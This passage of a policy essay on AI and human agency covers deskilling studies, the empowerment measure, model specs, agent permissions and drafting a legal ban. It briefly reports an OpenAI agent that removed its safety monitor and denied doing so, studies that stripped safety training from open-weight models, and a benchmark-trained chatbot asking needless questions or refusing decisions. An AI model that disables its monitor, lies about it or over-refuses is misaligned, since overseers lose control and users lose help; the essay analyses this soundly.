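- **H2.** The AI needs minimal human input to do its best.
- **H3.** Human and AI are equal partners and outperform either alone.
- **H4.** The AI needs human input to complete the task.
- **H5.** The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts rated the same 844 tasks according to what AI systems could do. The two groups chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks. For 47.5%, the workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and for about a quarter they wanted less. Workers leaned towards letting AI take over completely for 46.1% of tasks, most often to free time for more valuable work, but for only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media.

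The gap between workers' and experts' ratings shows where automation would probably take away a role people want to keep. But workers rated how much collaboration a task would need to be done effectively, which differs slightly from how much they would like. A proofreader who chose H4 may have wanted to stay involved, or may have doubted that AI could do the job. The experts' ratings are also dated, because they describe the systems of early 2025.

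Even a perfect measure of workers' wishes would not establish whether an employer had wronged them. The experts placed travel agents mostly at H1, and customers may gain from booking their own trips, regardless of what the agents want. Shao and colleagues surveyed the people who do the work, so their results leave out others affected by it, such as loan applicants whose files an analyst used to read.

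### Skill once the AI is gone

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight suspicious growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

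If AI caused the whole drop, the doctors were missing adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients and the season may have differed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about blaming AI alone.

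A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
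|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, and neither group's skill measurably declined afterwards.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, its results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, while the Polish estimate was a fall of between 11% and 47%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25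 procedures or fewer in the last phase. The inexperienced group had also gained an average of 17 months of practice by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

Other studies add to the disagreement. Taishi Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held up over three years, though doctors may have improved with practice over that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and reported that training with AI improved trainees' later work. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of colorectal cancer technology, reasonably calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

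Random assignment removes many of these doubts. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. Some could ask GPT-5 for help with fractions or reading questions, while the others worked alone. After 10 to 15 minutes, everyone got three more questions to do without AI and could skip any of them without penalty.

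| Experiment | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that probably exaggerated the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but members of the AI group could meet that threshold by copying the AI's answers. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more weak students remained there. In the second version, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

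How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second version, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose their own approach, so the difference may reflect their motivation. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same limitation. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not.

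These experiments may also reflect missed practice more than lost skill. The control group had just worked through problems, while many in the AI group had copied answers. Someone who never learned the streets and someone who forgot them both need a navigation app, but only the second has lost an ability. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that such results do not by themselves establish durable skill loss. It also mentions an experiment that detected no later decline.

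### Empowerment in bits

A measure from information theory avoids questions about skill and satisfaction by counting what a person's actions can bring about. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005 under the name "empowerment". It is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and its later state:

E(s) = max I(A; S′), taken over all p(a)

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

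Here s is the present situation, A the action, S′ the later state, and p(a) the probability of choosing each action. H measures uncertainty in bits, and n equally likely outcomes give log₂ n bits. Mutual information is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state.

A tenant is in the kitchen of a four-room flat with smart locks. Within a minute she can be in any of the four rooms, including the kitchen. If she chooses each equally often, an observer who doesn't know her choice has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will be, and an observer who knows it has none. Her empowerment is the difference, 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If the landlord remotely locks the bedroom and the study, trying either door leaves her in the kitchen. She can then reach only the kitchen and the bathroom, so her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

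The formula takes a maximum because a person's habits can make her options seem fewer than they are. If the tenant tried all four rooms equally often, she would be in the kitchen three times out of four, and the mutual information would be only 0.81 bits. It reaches a full bit if she chooses the bathroom half the time. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives a starker example, with 100 actions of which 99 lead to the same place. Choosing among them at random gives almost no information, but the agent can reach two distinct outcomes and so has a full bit of empowerment.

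Empowerment can also reveal a loss that counting rooms would miss. Suppose every door is open but the tenant depends on a robotic wheelchair. If the wheelchair follows her commands half the time and otherwise goes to one of the four rooms at random, her empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 0.45. If her commands have no effect, her empowerment is zero even though every door is open. The measure therefore reflects control over the outcome as well as the range of options, which partly explains why some researchers want to train assistants to increase it.

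Empowerment is measured in bits, which don't reflect the moral importance of the options. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not of reward. A choice among forty ringtones counts as 5.3 bits, while a choice between two lenders counts as one. Locking a tenant out of her bedroom and study reduces her empowerment by exactly as much as locking her out of her bathroom and study.

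Someone also has to decide what counts as a different outcome. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the parts of the future that the agent wants to control, and changing it can change the result. The time allowed can also change the result, since the tenant could reach the shops in an hour. An authority could make these choices sensibly for one flat, but in a case about a chatbot, the provider would dispute each one.

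The formula also does not account for consent. Ulysses, who chose to be tied to the mast, has almost no empowerment while he is there, and the same is true of a prisoner in chains. It also leaves out other people unless someone adds them. If the tenant gained control of her flatmate's lock, her score could rise while his fell, and the sum of the two might not change.

A less obvious problem is that the measure can miss deception. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) stresses that the maximum is a way of scoring a situation, not a prediction of what the person will do. When the loan broker's chatbot tells its user that no cheaper loan exists, he could still apply to the credit union, so his score is one bit both before and after the lie. A driver who has forgotten the streets could still make every correct turn, so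 her score also stays the same unless it counts only actions she knows how to choose. Restricting it that way would require researchers to test her skill, which brings back the difficulties of the colonoscopy studies.

### Worse than what?

The studies measure loss against different baselines. Budzyń and colleagues compared doctors with their own past performance, Liu and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who did not, and Sturgeon and colleagues compared chatbots' replies with an ideal reply.

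The most useful comparison for a legal finding is between two designs of the same product. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students unrestricted AI help with mathematics and others an AI tutor that guided them towards the answer. Students with unrestricted help did better in practice but worse on later unaided work than students who had no AI. The tutor largely avoided that harm. Its results show that the provider could have caused less harm with the same technology, even if any tool makes people rely on it.

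Patients can benefit from AI even when it has been proven to reduce their doctors' skill. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using AI. After years of using it, they find adenomas in 34% of patients when the software is available and 22% when it isn't. If it is unavailable one day in ten, the average detection rate is 32.8%, and patients are better off than before. Yet the doctors have become worse at noticing what the software overlooks, and the hospital would find it harder to leave its supplier. Whether a regulator should call this harm depends on whether the rule protects patients' health or doctors' ability to judge for themselves.

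### Contented users and slow effects

People may not report a loss of agency when asked, because they adjust their wishes to what they have. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. A clerk who has approved rankings for ten years may sincerely say that she never wanted to judge the files herself. If Shao and colleagues repeated their survey in 2035 and the gap between workers and experts had closed, workers might have got what they wanted or stopped wanting it.

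Researchers can reduce this problem without dismissing what people say. They can survey workers before and after an employer introduces a system, or let users try the alternative for a month and then choose. If a widower spends a month at a social club and still prefers his chatbot, his choice is better evidence than a satisfaction score, and an official would need a very good reason to overrule it.

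Long-term effects are harder to measure. Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after taking the AI away and don't know whether the effect lasted until the next day. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations. Longer studies are difficult because people gain experience, change jobs and drop out, and because the product changes. Within 19 months, Grok went from the highest failure rate in Huang and colleagues' tests to the lowest, so a three-year study of its users would have mixed the effects of very different chatbots.

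A hospital group could stagger the software's introduction, choosing at random which clinics get it this year and which get it next year, and ask doctors at all of them to work without it on a few days each month. Results from the clinics still waiting would show how much of any change came from the season, the patients or ordinary practice.

### From a group difference to a legal finding

In an ordinary civil claim, a person usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their loss. A real difference between groups may not be enough to show this. In Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, the AI group failed to solve 29% of the problems and the control group 23%. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 23 of every 29 failures would have happened anyway, so the chance that AI caused a particular failure is only about 21%. In the reading experiment, the failure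 rates were 24% and 11%, which puts that chance at about 54%. The reading result could just meet the standard, at least for a question that a student got wrong a few minutes after using AI.

A regulator can act on group evidence more easily, because it need not identify who would have succeeded without the product. But it still has to show that the product breaks a rule. The AI Act's ban on manipulation requires both a forbidden technique and significant harm, and polyp-detection software that works as advertised uses no such technique, however much skill its users lose. Evidence of deskilling would be more relevant to a hospital's duty of care to patients. A hospital that knows of the Polish result but never checks how well its doctors work without AI would have difficulty explaining why, even though the Norwegian trial gives it some reason to expect good results.

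## Building the limit into the system

It can take months to prove that a product has made people less able to decide for themselves, and by then they have already been harmed. A provider can act earlier by building a limit into the product, using methods that guarantee different things. It can write rules and train the model to follow them, change what training rewards, restrict what the system can access, or test the model and withhold it from release if it fails.

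| Limit | What it guarantees | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules used in training | Forbidden behaviour becomes rarer | Further training or, for some rules, a simple instruction |
| A training objective | The model favours whatever the objective measures, flaws included | Further training |
| Permissions, approvals and stop functions | The system cannot take the blocked action by that route | A change to the software around the model |
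| Tests before release | The tested version behaved acceptably in the tested situations | Any later change to the model, its instructions or its tools |

### Rules for handing over a task

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, and trains them to follow it. The revision of 29 October 2026 made human agency one of five main values. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

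The detailed rules allow delegation. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), when a request conflicts with the user's wish to learn a skill, OpenAI's GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. It should not respond to a request for help with an unwanted lecture. As far as the user's goals allow, it should encourage contact with other people and not become a substitute for relationships.

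A student who has said she wants to learn programming would therefore get a choice when she asks for a finished program, while someone who never mentioned learning would get the program. This respects people's decisions to delegate, but it does little for those who gradually lose a skill they never thought to mention.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. GPT would break the rules by placing the order straight away, which ignores the earlier request, or by flatly refusing, which gives that request too much weight. It should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding.

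Asking people whether they are making a deliberate exception gives them a moment to reflect but does not bind them. That is sensible for a limit on eating cake, but Ulysses would have told his crew that his exception was deliberate. Gamblers who want a real commitment need a limit they cannot lift by talking to the system.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's reason for not going further. A model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. The UN disability committee draws a similar line between supporting a decision and substituting for it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have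 answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The cake example is open to that criticism, since asking takes almost no effort. A harder case would be a user who has dismissed the same question every night for a month.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explanation and character than on rules. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. Such reliance is a different matter if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in their interest. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

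Anthropic's test can protect the teenager who is still chatting at three in the morning, even if she has never said she wants to sleep. But she hasn't reflected yet, so Claude has to guess what she would conclude, and a wrong guess is the paternalism that OpenAI warns against. Both companies still face this trade-off, though OpenAI gives more weight to what users have said, while Anthropic leaves more room for inference.

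### Who can switch the rules off

OpenAI gives every rule in the Model Spec one of five levels of authority. Nothing in a conversation can override a rule at the Root level, and only OpenAI can change a rule at the System level. Developers can change Developer rules, users can override User rules by saying so, and context alone can override a Guideline.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. Newsroom America lists support for human agency among the new defaults. However, OpenAI placed at the Root level a new rule that GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it. Users and developers can therefore change much of the protection for users' own agency, but not the rule that keeps the model under human control.

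There is a good argument for making the limit adjustable. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if the company trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. A person who wants finished answers without hints should also be able to ask for them.

The argument is much weaker for developers. The default is not there to protect a loan broker who builds a debt-advice chatbot on someone else's model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) does contain a firmer commitment not to allow the use of its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz found these red lines unchanged. But keeping a promise about how customers use a model depends partly on the company noticing what they do. Anthropic's constitution puts a similar limit into Claude's own instructions. Businesses may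 narrow Claude's tasks or give it a persona, but may not have it manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency. A rule that protects users' agency should work this way, so that only the user can waive it.

People outside the conversation have less protection. The October revision moved the rule on side effects from the Root level to the User level. GPT still needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm others beyond what social norms allow, but that permission now presumably comes from the user, not from the person affected, such as a housing applicant.

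Models also follow the rules unevenly. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's rules already prohibited the flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update. It also checked 16 models from six developers against the developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Few outsiders have advised companies on how to write such documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance and lists eight open problems. Published rules are still useful because an authority can check a company's product against the company's own standard.

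### Maximum empowerment or a floor

A training objective determines what training rewards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, the company writes that AI should "maximize human empowerment". That is a statement of policy, but researchers have tried to train systems on something similar. They use the information-theoretic measure of a person's influence on their own future. In a simple form, the objective is:

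max over π of E(π)

Here π is the assistant's way of behaving, and E(π) is the person's expected empowerment, in bits, when the assistant behaves that way. The alternative is to maximise usefulness, U(π), while keeping empowerment above a floor:

max over π of U(π), subject to E(π) ≥ E_min

Suppose an assistant controls the heating and the locks in a four-room flat. It can save money by closing off rooms, which leaves the tenant fewer places to go.

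| What the assistant does | Monthly saving | Rooms she can reach | Her empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks nothing | €0 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Locks the study | €40 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Locks the study and the bedroom | €60 | 2 | 1 bit |

An assistant that maximises savings locks both rooms, while one that maximises empowerment locks neither. If the first assistant must also keep empowerment at or above a floor of 1.5 bits, it locks only the study. A ban on diminishing human agency resembles this floor because it forbids systems from reducing agency but does not require them to maximise it.

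The floor is hard to set. If it equals the 2 bits the tenant had before she installed the assistant, she cannot give up her study for €40 even if she never uses the room. Letting her lower the floor would solve this, as long as her landlord could not lower it for her. Also, nothing makes the assistant leave her more than the floor, so a badly chosen floor soon becomes what everyone gets.

Work on empowering assistants began because an assistant that guesses a person's goals wrongly may block what the person wants. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues instead rewarded an assistant for keeping many outcomes within the person's reach, which is known as empowerment. They tested it in simulations and in a game where a human and a computer land a spacecraft together. Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate empowerment with less computation and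 tried it in larger simulated tasks, including a cooking game.

Evan Ellis, Myers and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Their coding assistant writes the text that it can predict with confidence and stops where the programmer probably faces a real choice. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 31% higher. This result is encouraging, but a predictable choice can still be important. For instance, most programmers might copy a standard form that collects customers' dates of birth for no good reason. The study also did not test whether programmers kept their skills.

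Empowering one person can also disempower another. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) showed this in small simulated worlds with more than one person. Assistants trained to empower one person could greatly reduce another's influence and rewards. Training for joint empowerment reduced the harm but left the user somewhat worse off.

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham (2025) propose an objective that takes everyone into account. They measure a person's power by how well that person could achieve a wide variety of possible goals, given limited rationality and the way others are likely to behave. They then combine the scores so that inequality counts against the total. In a much simplified version, where P is each person's power, the system maximises:

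−(1/P₁ + 1/P₂)

If two flatmates each have a power of 4, the result is −0.5. If one has 7 and the other has 1, it is −1.14, so the equal arrangement scores higher although the total power is the same. Heitzig and Potham also want the system to maximise only "softly", choosing better-scoring actions more often but not always the top one. This limits the damage when the measure is wrong. They cautiously suggest that such an objective could be safer than maximising people's utility directly, but their evidence comes from theory and simple examples, and someone would still have to decide which goals count.

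Catalin Mitelut and colleagues (2023) give the main reason for a separate objective of this kind. They argue that a system can do what people intend and still deplete their agency, because it can also change what they intend. For example, a user may sincerely tell a chatbot to keep chatting because earlier chats led them to want this.

OpenAI's reason for preferring instructions also applies here. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". A system that maximised human power might disobey an order it concluded would reduce that power. A floor on human power fits this concern better, because people's instructions still decide everything above it. It also fits the idea of a prohibition. But a floor protects people only from harms that the measure of power captures, and a lie about cheaper loans can leave a borrower's measured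 empowerment unchanged.

For a general chatbot, engineers would probably have to train on something easier to count, such as clarifying questions or replies that leave a decision to the user. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using their own benchmark, which scores such behaviour, as a training target. Suppose a chatbot learns to ask one needless question in each of 20 tasks a day, and each takes 30 seconds to answer. Its user loses ten minutes a day and gets into the habit of dismissing questions without reading them, including those that matter. A model that scores well by refusing to make important decisions may also refuse to recommend a mortgage to someone who has compared offers for months and wants a second opinion. Both models would score higher on the benchmark while giving their users less help in acting on their own aims.

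### Limits outside the model

Trained behaviour can always fail, so some limits belong in the surrounding software. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe six ways of adjusting what an AI agent can do and how far it acts without people. (They call the first of these the system's "agency", which has nothing to do with human agency.) Four of the six are especially useful for a prohibition:

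- **Tool fencing.** The software that carries out a request rejects forbidden targets or values, whatever the model asks for.
- **Write staging.** The agent can only write drafts, which have no effect until someone commits them.
- **Checkpoints.** The process always stops at a fixed step until a person approves.
- **Escalation.** The agent hands a case to a person when it is unsure or has reached the limits of its task.

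Suppose the housing office replaces its ranking program with an agent that reads applications, orders the list, writes letters and removes people who no longer qualify. The office could lock the field that removes an applicant, so that only a human can fill it in, and hold letters as drafts. If the agent proposes 12 removals among the day's 200 files and the clerk has to approve only those, she has 40 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, compared with 2.4 minutes if she reviewed every file. But nobody would check the order of the list, and an applicant in 140th place may lose as much as one the office removes.

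Fencing gives the strongest guarantee of the four because it doesn't rely on the model following instructions or the clerk paying attention. But it works only for acts that a program can recognise. Software can block a payment above €500 or a change to a named field, but it can't block manipulation in the same way, because manipulative and kind sentences are both ordinary text.

Escalation is weaker because the agent's own assessment triggers it. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public body used AI to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. As the software became more accurate, the designers dropped the checkpoint before each email and sent only low-confidence cases to an expert. That seems reasonable for mail, since the recipient can send back a misdirected document, but in decisions about housing or dismissals it would let through mistakes that the system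 made with high confidence.

People who use AI agents tend to stop approving each step as they gain experience. When Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's coding agent in 2026, they found that new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which could be better oversight. But interruption helps only if the harm is slow or reversible. Required approval is therefore most useful for a few acts that nobody can undo. If an office requires it for everything, people will probably approve requests without checking them.

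A stop function has to work regardless of what the model does. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI, one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so. An agent with permission to edit its own monitor has, in effect, permission to switch it off. The stop should cut the agent's access to its tools from outside. The organisation also needs a way to carry on without the agent. If nobody at the housing office can still rank applicants by hand, the manager can't stop the agent without also stopping the ranking.

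Session limits are the simplest restraint on companion chatbots, and an inspector can check a two-hour cap with a clock. But a cap limits time rather than dependence. It would hardly affect the hypothetical companion mode whose users average 100 minutes a day, and a determined user could open a second app. A compulsory cap also overrides an adult's choice. Users could instead set their own cap, with any increase taking effect only after 24 hours. Their earlier decision would then bind them for a short, known period, even if the model persuaded them to raise the cap during a late-night session.

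Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the businesses that adapt it may never learn of those weaknesses. The developer is therefore well placed to train the model against manipulation, and the housing office is well placed to decide which fields to restrict.

### Tests before release

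Some companies also test for manipulation before releasing a model. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds at which models need extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked under its own framework in April 2025 and left it to its behaviour rules and usage policies.

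The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that signatories must assess for their most powerful models. This risk covers strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signing is voluntary, and companies define their own levels of acceptable risk. Like DeepMind's threshold, the code is about large-scale harm, so a model could pass both tests and still work well in the broker's chatbot.

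Testers have to decide whether to measure how often a model tries to manipulate people or how well the manipulation works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* found that the frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict their success. A company that counted only suspicious phrases could therefore pass a model that rarely tries to manipulate people but is effective when it does.

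Rare harms are also easy to miss. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would have about a 47% chance of containing no case. Testers therefore need to provoke the behaviour, with simulated users who are deluded, lonely or in debt, and to repeat the tests whenever the product changes. Frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

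### When anyone can change the model

All of these limits depend on the provider keeping control of the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and alter them. Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open models and found that refusal depended on a single direction in each model's internal activity. When they erased that direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

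Rules against fostering dependence are probably no harder to remove. A developer can make a companion clingier by training the model on clingy conversations. The original provider's session limits, approval steps and stop functions are part of its service, so they don't come with the weights.

This is a serious objection to relying on model training alone, but it doesn't make the other limits pointless. Someone who runs an altered model at home can remove every safeguard, but will mostly affect themselves. A company that offers a companion to 300,000 people has to run an app, take payments and keep accounts. An authority can require that company to build in a session limit or an exit, no matter who trained the model.

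## From principle to enforceable rule

A regulator needs legal authority to require a safeguard in a companion app, even when it knows which safeguard the app should have. Legislators can enact the principle as a short list of bans, a general standard, a requirement to obtain a licence before release, or a duty backed by liability. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with human agency.

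### Four ways to enact the principle

| Form | Who decides | Who must prove what | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of bans | Legislators, in advance | The authority proves every element of a listed practice | The product stays on sale |
| General standard | Judges, afterwards | The claimant shows a loss of agency, and the company has to justify it | Nobody knows until a court rules |
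| Licence before release | A regulator, in advance | The company shows that its product is acceptable | The product stays off the market |
| Duty with liability | The company first, then a court | The injured person proves a breach, a loss and the link between them | The injured person bears the loss |

A short list suits conduct that almost everyone rejects. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell and other members of an advisory council write that a red line should ideally be well defined and measurable, obviously unacceptable, and the same everywhere. A ban on chatbots that coax children into self-harm comes close to meeting these criteria, but a ban on "diminishing human agency" does not meet the first. Russell and the other contributors concede that even advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on what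 the user already knows.

Lists of banned practices also have gaps. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Act's original bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, according to Bertuzzi's *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (2026). Only new legislation can extend the list, and the ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes began to apply 22 months after the first eight bans.

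A general standard has no such gaps. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) starts from human rights law, which requires restrictions on rights to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Applying this test to the warehouse that dismissed a packer based on a ranking would mean deciding whether the company needed the ranking and whether a less drastic method, such as asking her supervisor, would have worked. Those are sensible questions about one packer, but a company cannot answer them before it buys the software. Global Partners Digital itself uses the test to argue for specific red lines, including social scoring and systems built to manipulate.

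Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company. The company might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. But nobody could yet write a convincing safety case about human agency, because no study has established the long-term effects of any AI product. A regulator would have to either refuse nearly every application or approve systems without convincing evidence. Licensing also needs staff. The EU's model evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each application took one person four weeks, the unit could decide about 400 a year.

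A duty enforced through liability doesn't require products to be approved in advance, and it can cover products that nobody foresaw. But causation is hard to prove, since a driver whose sense of direction has faded can rarely show that one app caused it. Legislators can shift part of the burden of proof to the company, as California did for employers in SB 947.

These forms can work together. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for outright bans on some uses, prior approval for other high-risk systems, due diligence duties for everyone in the supply chain and a single regulator with power to punish. The committee found that British law currently applies mostly once someone deploys a system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. Combining these forms makes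 sense because whether wrongly allowing a system does more harm than needlessly delaying one depends on its use. Allowing a system that manipulates suicidal teenagers is much worse than delaying a harmless one, but for navigation apps the delay would be much worse.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below combines the seven parts of a prohibition. It applies to each function of a product separately and covers foreseeable effects because purposes are hard to prove.

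> (1) A provider or deployer must not supply or use an AI function whose purpose or foreseeable effect is to:
>
> (a) direct people's behaviour by bypassing or overpowering their judgement;
>
> (b) take decisions that significantly affect people without meaningful human involvement; or
>
> (c) substantially and lastingly reduce people's ability, options or authority to decide, compared with a reasonable alternative.
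>
> (2) Paragraph 1 does not apply if everyone affected freely chose the function and can stop using it without serious loss, or if a statute authorises its use.
>
> (3) The authority must prove a breach of paragraph 1. A company that relies on paragraph 2 must prove that it applies.
>
> (4) The authority may order a company to change or withdraw the function. It may also fine a company that intended the result, or ignored evidence of it, up to 4% of annual turnover.

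Each of the following cases exposes a fault in the wording.

| Case | Result | Does it seem right? | Word responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short-video recommender trained to keep people watching | Lawful, because users chose the app and can delete it | Wrong for people who try to stop and fail | "can" |
| A prison system that schedules meals, work and visits | Lawful, because a statute lets prisons set timetables | Right for meals, wrong if it cuts visits to save money | "authorises" |
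| A brain implant that suppresses tremor | Unlawful, because it changes movements without engaging judgement | Wrong | "behaviour" |
| An agent that runs a disabled woman's household | Unlawful, because she could not manage without it | Wrong | "loss" |
| A firm that replaces all its managers with software | Unlawful, because managers lose authority and no human decides on dismissals | Right about dismissals, wrong about the managers | "authority" |

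**The recommender.** Anyone can delete the app in seconds, so the company easily meets the exception if "can" means "is allowed to". But suppose three-quarters of the users who set themselves a daily limit break it within a month. These users are allowed to stop but plainly struggle to. The clause could require the company to show that most people who try to cut down succeed, which would mean collecting data it may prefer not to have.

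Prisoners never chose the system, so the prison relies on its statutory power to set a timetable. That power covers mealtimes, but it would also cover cutting visits from four a month to one to reduce the number of guards needed. Under the human rights test, the prison would also have to show that the cut was necessary and proportionate. Adding "necessary and proportionate" to the exception makes it less predictable, but without those words any broad statute would defeat the clause.

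The implant detects signals in the brain and adjusts its current whether or not the patient is thinking about her hand. She chose it, but the exception doesn't apply because her tremor returns when she switches it off, which is a serious loss. The rule therefore wrongly prohibits a device that gives her back the use of her hand. The problem starts with the word "behaviour", which covers her tremor even though she doesn't tremble for a reason. "Choices" would be a better word. It would still cover an implant that made its owner gamble, and stimulators have made some people with Parkinson's disease impulsive.

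The household agent orders food, pays bills, books carers and controls the heating, following preferences that the woman revises every week. Without it she would probably have to move into a care home. The exception therefore covers trivial tools but not the ones people most need. The exception should count only losses that the provider caused or could reasonably prevent, for example by letting her move her settings to a competitor. If the agent dismisses a carer on its own, however, paragraph 1(b) rightly applies, because the carer never chose that arrangement.

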